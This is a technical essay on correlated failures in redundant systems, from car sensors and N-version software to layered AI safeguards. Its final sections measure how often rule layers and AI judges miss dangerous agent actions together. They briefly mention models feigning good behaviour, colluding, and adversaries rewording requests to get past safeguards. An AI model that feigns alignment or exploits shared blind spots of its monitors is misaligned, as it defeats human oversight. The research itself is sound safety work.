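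Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, a paper from Mobileye's parent company Intel, gives a goal for this design of at least 10⁷ hours between dangerous sensing failures. If each system fails once in 10⁴ hours and they fail independently, Weast multiplies the two figures to get 10⁸ hours. A fleet of 100 cars could demonstrate 10⁴ hours between failures in a few months. This is realistic because 95% confidence takes about 30,000 failure-free hours, or 300 hours per car.

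Multiplying hours by hours is not quite right, however, even if the systems are independent. The product of their probabilities of failing in a given hour is the chance that both fail at some point in that hour, but how often the failures overlap depends on how long they last. If each lasts a few seconds, overlaps are much rarer than Weast's figure. If mud on a lens or a misaligned radar goes unnoticed for ten hours, independent failures overlap about once in five million hours, which is too often to meet the goal.

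As of August 2026, Mobileye still argued for testing each channel separately. Its *True Redundancy* estimated that each channel needs tens of thousands of hours of validation, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that merges all its sensor data early. It gave no figures for how often the two channels fail together.

Mobileye's safety targets have changed since 2017. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), a paper with Mobileye co-authors, uses a goal of 10⁶ or 10⁷ hours between collisions, which isn't directly comparable with the 2017 target because that counted deaths. The paper also models how many sensing errors lead to a collision, since an error matters only in a critical situation. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) require the time between failures to be at least as good as the human record but say this is not enough.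 The system must also eliminate "unreasonable risk", and the company must be open about which risks it considers unreasonable.

### How much data would establish independence?

Separate tests provide no information about c, which concerns what one layer does when another has failed.

Suppose two layers each fail on 0.1% of trials, and a tester runs both on the same 100,000 cases. The first layer fails about 100 times. If the layers are independent, the expected number of joint failures is 0.1, so the tester will probably see none. If the second layer works in all 100 cases where the first failed, the tester can conclude only that it fails on at most 3% of such cases. The joint failure probability is therefore at most 0.001 × 0.03, or 3 × 10⁻⁵. This bound is 30 times the one in a million that comes from multiplying the two failure rates, so c could be anything up to 30.

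Counting joint failures directly gives the same bound of 3 × 10⁻⁵, because there were none in 100,000 trials. Splitting the joint probability into a layer's failure rate and a conditional probability therefore saves no trials here, but it can save work. If the second layer is a human reviewer, they need to see only the 100 cases that the first layer got wrong instead of all 100,000.

Showing that c is at most 10 would take 300,000 joint trials without a coincidence. Showing that c is at most 1.1 would take about 270 million trials. The zero-failure bound requires 2.7 million trials without a coincidence, but even independent layers would fail together two or three times on average in that many. The tester would instead have to estimate the rate of coincidences to within about 10%, which takes roughly 270 coincidences.

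Gottschalk and colleagues came to the same conclusion using *correlation*, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 for failures that always coincide. In their best case, two independent networks reduce the number of test images needed from 1.5 trillion to 52 million. A correlation of only 0.01 raises that to 37 billion. Demonstrating that the correlation is low enough for the full reduction takes about as many images as testing the whole system directly. Their formula for this last result relies on a normal approximation, which is doubtful for such rare failures, but counting coincident failures leads to the same conclusion without it.

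Two small image-recognition networks that read handwritten letters had an error correlation of 0.71 when trained on the same examples. Training them on separate examples reduced the correlation to about 0.58, while using a different network design made almost no difference. Five networks that each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle had an average correlation of about 0.25, though each was also less accurate.

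For two layers with the same failure probability p, a correlation ρ corresponds to

c = 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p

The networks with different views failed on about a quarter of the digits, so a correlation of 0.25 corresponds to a c of only 1.75. If the same correlation persisted in modules that fail once in 1,000 trials, c would be about 250. A small c measured on modules that fail often is therefore poor evidence that c will be small for reliable ones. It would stay small only if correlation fell in proportion to the failure rate, and these experiments cannot show whether it does.

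### Butler and Finelli's objection

The problem is much older than self-driving cars. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make aircraft software extremely reliable by having separate teams each write a version and combining the outputs by vote. In a 1991 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that no practical experiment could show that such a system meets a target like a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

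Write P₁₂ for the probability that versions 1 and 2 fail together, and so on. A majority vote among three versions then fails with probability

P(system fails) = P₁₂ + P₁₃ + P₂₃ − 2P₁₂₃

If the versions fail independently, every term in the formula is a product of small probabilities that testers can measure separately. Otherwise, the formula contains joint failure probabilities that can't be split up this way. Each must be no larger than the target for the whole system, because the system fails whenever any pair of versions fails together, so measuring them directly would take as long as testing the system. For a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, Butler and Finelli calculated that 10,000 copies of the system would have to run for an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

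A long test with no coincident failures can be badly misleading. In one of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence predicts that a given pair fails together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose that coincident failures actually occur once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would have a 92% chance of showing none. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the true figure is over 300 times higher.

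Butler and Finelli also considered whether a mathematical model of dependence could replace the missing measurements. Such a model would have to predict joint failures from quantities that testers can measure in a reasonable time. But experimenters can check its predictions only on software that fails often enough to produce joint failures, and would then have to extrapolate to software that almost never fails. Mobileye's constant c, proposed 25 years later, is a simple model of this kind. Experiments can disprove independence, as one by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program had already done, but they cannot confirm it for extremely reliable systems.

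### Physical differences as evidence

Besides test counts, evidence about dependence can come from how sensors work, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely mainly on this. Bad weather affects a camera but hardly affects radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but are unlikely to confuse a camera. Fog and heavy rain affect both cameras and lidar, but the camera may miss a real object, while the lidar may report a false one, or ghost, when its light bounces off droplets. The method limits misses and ghosts separately, so a miss by one sensor and a ghost from the other do not count as a joint failure. They add that a car whose sensors have trouble in fog will drive slowly, which makes a sudden stop less dangerous.

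Butler and Finelli accept similar reasoning for hardware. They think it reasonable to assume that processors fail independently if they have separate power supplies, electrical isolation and shielding, although they describe the assumption as "not provable or testable". They reject it for design errors because these come from human reasoning, and no known physical law keeps two teams from making the same mistake. Whether two channels can be assumed to fail independently therefore depends on why one of them misses a pedestrian. If the cause is glare on a lens, the physics of the sensors is good evidence that the radar will still work, but a different sensor may not help much with an unusual object that neither channel's software learned to recognise.

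The physical argument can support a very low failure probability only if it covers almost every failure. If two channels each miss a danger once in 100,000 hours and fail independently, they will both miss it together once in 10 billion hours. But if one in 10,000 of each channel's misses comes from a cause that always makes both channels miss, that cause alone produces a joint miss once in a billion hours, ten times as often. To rule this out, engineers would have to know the causes of more than 99.99% of the misses, and few channels fail 10,000 times in testing.

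For less extreme claims, the physical argument and joint testing can support each other. The physics gives engineers a reason to expect few coincident failures, and driving with both channels switched on can show whether the expected number is at least roughly right. A log of disagreements between the channels shows an error when only one channel misses a pedestrian, but not when both do, so testers also need some other record of what was there.

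## Why separately built modules fail on the same inputs

Some inputs are hard for almost anyone who builds a module, so separately built modules can fail on them together. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from *N-version programming*, the approach behind Butler and Finelli's objection, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978. N separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a vote among the programs' outputs.

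### Inputs of unequal difficulty

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA report, explains the dependence between module failures with a single function, the *difficulty* θ(x) of an input x. The difficulty is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on x, where the choice is among all the programs that teams might write for a specification, each weighted by how likely a team is to write it.

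If two teams work without any contact, their programs are two independent draws. On any given input x, both programs therefore fail with probability θ(x)². But users supply a mix of inputs, and averaging over the mix gives

P(one version fails) = E[θ]

P(both versions fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where Var(θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. The term E[θ]² is what the product rule predicts. Since a variance is never negative, the versions fail together at least as often as the product rule predicts, and exactly that often only if every input is equally difficult.

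Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each version then fails on 0.1% of all inputs, so under the product rule both would fail on 0.0001%. Both actually fail on 1% × 1/10 × 1/10 = 0.01% of inputs, a hundred times as many. If the first version fails, the input must be hard, so the second version's failure probability rises from 0.1% to 10%. In Mobileye's terms, c is 100, even though the two teams never communicated. A third version would reduce the joint failure probability by another factor of ten, not the factor of 1,000 given by the product rule.

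How much a second version helps depends on how hard the hard inputs are, not on how rare they are. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which most failures come from two inputs, on which a randomly chosen version fails with probability 0.6 and 0.7. One version fails 0.58% of the time and two fail together 0.37% of the time, so the second version prevents only about a third of the failures. The product rule would put the joint failure probability at 0.003%.

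Eckhardt and Lee's model also shows how much less voting can help when programs tend to fail on the same inputs. In one illustration, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each remaining input causes at most 10% of programs to fail. The average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. A majority vote among five programs reduces that failure rate about a hundredfold, while the independence formula predicts a reduction of more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting below one failure in a billion runs takes 17 programs rather than the five that the formula predicts.

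If more than half of the possible programs fail on some input, adding versions to the vote makes a wrong result on that input more likely, as happened on the hardest steps of Checkers Jumping. The best number of versions can then be limited, and in another of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations it is seven.

The model describes an average over all the pairs of programs that teams might write, so a particular pair might never fail on the same input. Nobody can measure θ(x) for a new project, because that would take many programs written to the same specification. The model therefore explains why multiplying the failure probabilities is wrong but doesn't provide a figure to use instead.

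### Different methods for different versions

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both versions come from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each version come from its own development method, such as a different programming language or way of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure probability becomes

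P(both versions fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B. The versions then fail together less often than the product rule predicts.

Suppose again that 1% of inputs are hard for each method and that each version fails on a tenth of its hard inputs. If no input is hard for both methods, the versions never fail together. If a tenth of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, the joint failure probability is 0.001%, which is ten times the product of the separate failure probabilities and a tenth of the figure for two versions built by the same method. The joint probability falls below the product only if fewer than 1% of A's hard inputs are also hard for B.

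Building the two modules by different methods is fairly safe even if nobody knows which inputs are hard. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, E[θ_A θ_B] is at most the average of E[θ_A²] and E[θ_B²]. The probability that both modules fail is therefore no higher for a mixed pair than the average for an all-A pair and an all-B pair. If one method is much better, a mixed pair can be worse than a pair built entirely by that method.

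*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes real faults in separately written programs for protecting a nuclear reactor that could not make both programs fail on the same input. One program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so at least one program was always right. Other pairs of faults in the same programs caused failures on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the failures were independent.

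Deliberate variety also has drawbacks. Airbus used it in the flight control software of its A320, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing did so because keeping the versions separate would restrict communication between software engineers and system engineers, and that communication is an important protection against errors in the requirements.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

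*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first experiment designed to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program to the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program, part of an imaginary missile defence system, had to examine up to 100 radar points, check 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

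Every program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. Each program had its own set of cases, because a common set might have removed shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program. They counted a failure if a program crashed or any of its 241 results differed from the reference.

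The programs were individually good, with six never failing and the worst failing on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, when about 126 would be expected if failures were independent. The excess is 100.51 standard deviations, far above the 2.33 that Knight and Leveson needed to reject independence with 99% confidence. At least three programs failed together on 704 inputs, and eight failed together on two, although the individual failure rates imply less than one input in the million on which three or more would fail.

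Students at the two universities found the same inputs hard. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Some students tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of 0° and forgot that 180° also means a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on all 37 inputs where the second did.

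Programs that share a mistake don't always fail on the same inputs. For example, four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

Joint failures don't require a shared mistake either. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently different logical errors in these programs caused correlated failures, because certain inputs made several parts of the problem difficult. Inspecting two programs for identical faults can therefore miss joint failures that running them on the same inputs could reveal.

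### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and several former students argued that a more disciplined development process would have given a different result. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their findings.

The critics called the development process casual and the 200 acceptance tests inadequate. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had also tested their own programs, and that the average failure rate, 0.0007, was lower than any the UCLA group had published. But better development can reduce shared faults. Bishop reports that in a later flight control experiment with much more thorough acceptance testing, 11 of 12 programs had no known faults by the end.

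The critics also objected to the use of students, although their own experiments used students too. One Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student who had none. Littlewood and colleagues also describe an experiment with industrial programmers, in which a second version masked about 70% of the first version's failures. This helped, but a reliable, independent second version would have masked nearly all of them.

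The UCLA group pointed to its own experiment, in which the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. That count doesn't directly test independence, which is a claim about failures rather than faults. A more relevant test came from a NASA project in which four universities produced 20 programs by a method closely related to UCLA's. The group that analysed those programs, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, also rejected independence.

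The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a system failure. One critic argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority of programs make the same error. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no result has failed too. The right definition depends on the application. An aircraft's flight controls have to keep working. Swedish railway signals turn red if their two programs disagree, so only matching errors are dangerous on the railway.

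Bishop suggested that the missile problem itself may be close to a worst case, because many of its conditions are true if any one of several groups of points meets a requirement. If a program misjudges one group, the error has no effect when another group meets the requirement. Errors in different programs therefore tend to show on the same inputs, even if the errors are independent. If other groups hide such errors on 99% of inputs, the programs fail together 100 times as often as independence predicts, as in the example with 1% hard inputs.

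This masking is a good explanation for some of the dependence, but it can't account for all of it. The NASA programs, which estimated an aircraft's acceleration from its sensors, had little scope for masking, yet three of them voting together were on average only four times as reliable as one. Many had nearly identical faults because their programmers had misunderstood the specification or the problem.

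Knight and Leveson made a narrower claim than either side of the debate suggests. They wrote that reliability figures calculated by assuming independence could be too optimistic, but that their result might not extend to other applications and did not mean that N-version programming doesn't work.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Writing 27 programs used to require 27 programmers. Coding agents, in which a language model writes, runs and corrects code, can now produce extra versions with much less human work. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used them to repeat the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

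The table compares the two experiments. Failures are averages per million inputs. The figure for a vote among three students' programs comes from *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000). The last row follows from the expected number of joint failures.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
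| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Such inputs if independent | About 126 | About 115 |
| Failures of one program | About 700 | 387 |
| Failures of three programs voting | 37 | 131 |
| Failures of three voting, if independent | About 1 | About 0.3 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but this does not show that agents write more reliable code than professionals. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog The Shape of Code, points out that later experiments with people also had much lower error rates.

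The agents had 3.7 times the expected number of coincidences, compared with ten times for the students. This measure may understate how dependent the agents' failures are, because it counts an input once, however many programs fail on it. Ron and colleagues found 419 coincidences within each of the three languages and only 429 when they pooled all the programs, so nearly all of them must involve the same inputs. The paper's counts of matching pairs imply that 16 programs failed on the same set of inputs, evidently these 419.

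Those 16 programs form 120 pairs, and each pair had 419 joint failures, or about 50,000 in total. If the programs had failed independently, all the pairs in the experiment together would have had about 116. The students' programs had about 4,550 pairwise joint failures, against an expected 128. The agents' programs therefore had over 400 times the expected number of joint failures, compared with about 36 times for the students' programs, so by this measure the agents' programs were far more dependent.

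Most of the shared failures came from two conditions that depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle is often enough. If the points are nearly in line, for example, the circle through them can be very large, while a circle whose diameter joins the two outermost points contains all three.

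Ron and colleagues blame most of the errors on weaknesses in the specification. This is unconvincing for the circle, because what they describe is a mathematical mistake. Their explanation better fits another fault, where the specification didn't say which of two equivalent angles to compare with a threshold. At limited precision, the choice changed the result in borderline cases, much as the cosines had in 1986.

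Failures remained dependent even when the programs were written in different languages and by different agents. Of the 146 pairs written in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The experiment has only one program for each combination of agent system, model and language, so it cannot separate the effect of changing the model from ordinary variation between runs. It also uses only one specification. The models may have learned the same mistakes from overlapping training data.

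Even so, when Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, voting reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. If one program has unusual faults, the other two in its group outvote it. But about a quarter of the groups contain at least two of the 16 programs with identical failures, and voting cannot correct those failures in these groups.

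### Twelve models on 224 problems

A single specification can be unrepresentative, whoever writes the programs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models on 224 programming-contest problems, using five programming languages and three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then measured how often a single program, or a group of programs voting, passed all the remaining tests for a problem.

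Single programs succeeded 88% of the time, groups of three 90% and groups of five 91%. Nogueira and colleagues divided each group's gain over single programs by the gain it would have had if its programs had failed independently. The ratio was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five, so with independent failures, groups of five would have succeeded roughly 95% of the time.

| How the programs in a group differ | Share of the independent gain, three programs | Share of the independent gain, five programs |
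|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most, changing the language helped less, and changing the prompt made little difference. The choice of models mattered too. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures of any pair, though the correlation was still positive. Together they achieved 0.59 of the independent gain in groups of three and 0.69 in groups of five. Littlewood and Miller's model predicts this kind of benefit when different inputs are hard for different methods.

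The comparison with independence assumes that every test for a problem is equally likely to cause a failure. Nogueira and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation. Some tests are harder than others, which is why separately written programs fail together. This unequal difficulty reduces the benefit users get from voting, just as it does in the experiment.

Nogueira and colleagues also report stronger dependence on *edge cases*, inputs at the limits of what a problem allows. The average excess of joint failures was 3.39 standard deviations on these tests and 2.04 on ordinary ones. Most of this difference could be due to the number of tests alone. There were about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests, and for the same correlation between two programs, the excess in standard deviations grows roughly with the square root of the number of tests.

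They inspected about 650 partly correct programs by hand to look for causes. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault: they used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values in the grid were arranged. A tester who saw only the failure patterns might have thought the programs were diverse.

No combination of models beat the best single one. Groups drawn from GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-OSS alone. The exact figures may not hold for the best models now available, because the experiment did not include the largest models and the stronger models among the twelve had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones.

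### How much redundancy still gains

The results of all these experiments are inconsistent with independent failures, and in every experiment voting made the average system more reliable. The gain varied widely. The students' programs failed 19 times less often in groups of three than singly, and the agents' programs only three times less often. For the NASA programs, Littlewood and colleagues calculated gains of 2 to 64 times, depending on which sensor failures the experimenters simulated.

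Hatton, a software researcher, argued in 1997 that the gain grows as the individual programs improve, and that several ordinary versions are therefore a better investment than one excellent version. Littlewood and colleagues tested this by removing the worst of the students' programs one at a time. The gain fell from 19 times to 7, then rose unevenly to as much as 92. In the NASA data, however, the gain was smallest under the conditions in which single programs were most reliable. Modelling by Littlewood and colleagues suggested that either trend is possible, so a gain measured on mediocre modules may not hold for good ones.

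The average gain from voting is also a poor predictor of the gain in a particular system. Some groups of three student-written programs were considerably less reliable than some single programs. More than half of the agents' programs never failed, and a buyer who could identify one of these would not need voting. But acceptance tests did not identify them, since all 48 programs had passed. For a buyer who can't tell the programs apart, voting mainly protects against choosing a very bad one.

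Commercial aircraft provide the longest practical record. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) reports that the parts of Airbus flight controls that use separately developed software had apparently had no critical failure, despite very extensive use. This is encouraging, but there is no comparable fleet without such software to show how much separate development contributed. The record also covers only the functions for which Airbus used separately developed software. A poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data caused an Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008, and that software had no separately developed backup.

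## Measuring how far layers of AI safeguards fail together

According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), AI developers increasingly combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. Safety engineers call this strategy *defence in depth*.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the protection from layered safeguards depends on whether they fail together. Suppose ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and a disaster happens only if all ten fail at once. The probability of disaster is 10⁻¹⁰ if the safeguards fail independently and 10% if they always fail together.

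To find out where real safeguards might fall in that range, Dung and Mai compared seven *alignment techniques* (methods of building or training an AI system so that it doesn't cause harm) by asking which of seven conditions could make each one fail. Three techniques that fit easily into current training share five of these conditions. One of them is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its outputs. For example, all three could fail if a model learns early on to feign good behaviour, or if judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.

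Some other techniques share fewer weaknesses. In *debate*, two AI systems argue before a human judge, while *representation engineering* adjusts a model's internal activity. Dung and Mai list only one weakness common to both in their table, so they recommend research on combining the two. That weakness, which affects six of the seven techniques, is that good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations.

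Dung and Mai call their conceptual analysis highly exploratory, and it contains no measured failure rates. Some entries in the table are also doubtful. The text lists deception and collusion as risks of *iterated amplification*, in which a person splits tasks into parts for AI systems to solve, but the table marks the technique as safe from both.

A correct list of the weaknesses that safeguards share is not enough to calculate the probability that they all fail together. Suppose ten safeguards can fail only under a certain condition, which holds 20% of the time, and each then has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others. Each safeguard fails 10% of the time overall, and all ten fail together about once in 5,000 occasions. If the condition instead held 10% of the time and always defeated every safeguard, each would still fail 10% of the time, but all ten would fail together 10%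 of the time.

### Comparing verdicts case by case

Testers can measure joint failures directly if the safeguards judge individual cases. They run every layer on the same cases with known answers and record each layer's verdict.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) did this for safeguards that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. It used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which the safeguards should have blocked. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns. The other four were AI judges, language models that read the action and give a verdict. Three were Anthropic's Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) and one was OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

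The Haiku and Opus judges each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about six of the same actions, or 1.1%, but they both missed 29, or 5.2%. Haiku therefore missed about half of the actions that Opus missed. The rule layer missed 75 actions, or 13.4%. Seven of these were also missed by Opus, which is 1.3% of all the dangerous actions and close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

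The simplest measure of dependence is the observed joint miss rate divided by the product of the separate miss rates. Ghanem (2026) calls this kind of ratio the *coincident-failure ratio* in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. It is 1 for independent layers, 4.7 for the two judges and 0.9 for the rule layer with Opus. Ghanem points out that independence depends on both the pair of modules and the mix of cases, so the same checker can be independent of one module and dependent on another. A human reviewer who reads an AI judge's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of that judge, which is one reason to collect their verdicts separately.

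Another measure is the correlation φ between the two layers' misses. If the layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of dangerous cases, then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The correlation is about 0.43 for Haiku and Opus and about −0.02 for the rule layer and Opus.

Yang also converts the joint miss rate into a *number of multiplication-equivalent layers*:

n = ln P(all miss) / ln g

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). The result, n, is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate g, that would have the observed joint miss rate. Two independent layers give n = 2. Haiku and Opus give n = ln 0.0518 / ln 0.1054 = 1.32, so the second judge adds the equivalent of about a third of an independent layer.

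This number has a floor. By the Fréchet limits, the joint miss rate is at most that of the best layer, so

n ≥ ln(smallest p) / ln g

The floor is 1 if the layers have equal miss rates, and higher if they don't. Suppose one layer misses 5% of cases and another misses 50%, including everything the first misses. The second layer is then useless as a backup, yet n is 1.62. The correlation is also misleadingly low at 0.23, although that is the highest value these miss rates allow. Yang therefore reports the floor next to each result.

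Four of Yang's pairs show the pattern.

| Pair | Each alone | Product | Both miss | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.06 | 1.06 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 13.4%, 17.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 2.13 | 1.06 |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 10.5%, 17.0% | 1.8% | 8.8% | 1.21 | 1.12 |

As with Mobileye's constant c, a value measured on layers that fail often may not hold for more reliable ones. With a correlation of 0.4, two layers protect as well as 1.34 independent layers if each misses 10% of cases, but only as well as 1.13 if each misses 0.1%.

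### How strong the evidence for the rule layer is

With only seven joint misses, the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate of the rule layer and Opus runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%, so the true rate could be anywhere from about a third of the product of their individual miss rates to nearly twice that product.

Yang tested whether the data were sufficient to show that the layers fail independently, and they were not. The main test required the odds of one layer missing a case to change by less than a factor of two when the other layer missed it. None of the four pairs that combined the rule layer with a judge passed. All four passed a looser test, which required a correlation below 0.30. Yang had included pairs of judges as a check, and discarded the looser test because two judges that clearly failed together also passed it.

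The evidence that a judge adds more when paired with rules than with another judge is stronger than the evidence that rules and judges fail independently. Yang repeated the experiment with fixed versions of the three Claude judges. The repeat used an earlier version of Sonnet, which missed 21 dangerous actions, compared with 95 for the version in the first experiment. Pairs of the rule layer and a judge were still worth more layers (1.80 to 2.39) than pairs of judges (1.24 to 1.69).

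Such changes of version can also happen unnoticed. In 50 of the 112 batches that Yang sent to Opus in the main experiment, an older version answered than the one requested. For 36 of these, the only sign was the model name recorded with each answer. Testers also have to keep clues to the right answer out of the cases. A judge model from DeepSeek missed five dangerous actions in one group of cases, but none when it was given the human-written descriptions, which often named the threat.

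Using judges from different companies made little difference, since the DeepSeek judge's misses overlapped with the other judges' misses about as much as the Claude judges' misses overlapped with each other. Variation in difficulty between inputs, which is how Eckhardt and Lee's model explains joint failures, accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses.

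Larger panels of AI judges have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independence predicts less than one item in the whole test. A standard formula for the effective number of votes gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

At that average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that another panel of ten judges was worth 3.51 independent ones, and that their shared errors had no simple explanation in model family, prompt style or training seed. Effective votes are not interchangeable with Yang's equivalent layers, because they measure how much evidence a panel's vote contains, while equivalent layers measure how often all layers miss together.

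### Escalations and unfamiliar cases

A layer can also escalate an action to a human reviewer, and Yang's results depend on how the tester counts these escalations. In the table, they count as catches. That is right if a reviewer then stops every dangerous action, but if nobody reviews the escalations, they are misses.

The choice to count escalations as catches or as misses mattered most for GPT-5.5, which escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if escalations counted as catches and 9.8% if they counted as misses. The choice also changed the comparison between adding another judge and adding the rule layer.

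| | Escalations count as catches | Escalations count as misses |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by all three Claude judges | 26 | 32 |
| Of these, caught by GPT-5.5 | 21 | 13 |
| Of these, caught by the rule layer | 22 | 28 |

A fourth judge looks almost as useful as the rule layer by the first count, but by the second count the rule layer catches more than twice as many of the remaining cases as the fourth judge does. The true figures for a system with human reviewers lie between the two counts, depending on how often the reviewers approve a dangerous action. Pairs that included the rule layer were more useful than pairs of judges by both counts.

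The rule layer missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions (53%) in areas that its authors had not written it for, such as cloud accounts and software supply chains, compared with about 6% of the other dangerous actions. The 6% understates how often the rules miss, because their authors had tuned them on some of those other cases and added missing rules after seeing more of them. With only 87 cases, Yang could not tell whether the rule layer's misses depended less on the judges' misses than the judges' misses did on each other. Even if the layers' misses were independent, a layer that misses half of the dangerous actions would only halve the number that get past the other layer.

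Yang also tested the layers on 558 risky pieces of code collected by another research team, and every layer missed most of them. For pairs that included the rule layer, the misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, and pairs of judges still overlapped more. The near-independence in the main experiment may therefore not hold for a different mix of cases.

A layer's own accuracy was also a poor guide to its value as a backup. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's miss rate by about a fifth, but the judges would already have stopped every additional dangerous action the rules caught, whichever three of the four were in use.

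### Layers tested alone and layers assembled

Yang's cases were fixed in advance, whereas people who want to misuse an AI system can change their requests to get past its safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied seven safeguards around a language model with adversarial tests that adapted to each safeguard. They distinguish three quantities that researchers often confuse:

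- **Shared vulnerability:** whether the same harmful requests succeed against two safeguards when the test adapts to each one separately.
- **Joint failure on an input:** whether two safeguards fail on exactly the same input, which is what the correlation formula above requires.
- **The assembled system's failure rate:** how often an adversary gets past all the safeguards working together.

None of these determines the others. For example, two safeguards may each fail on the same harmful request but on different wordings of it, so together they would stop both versions.

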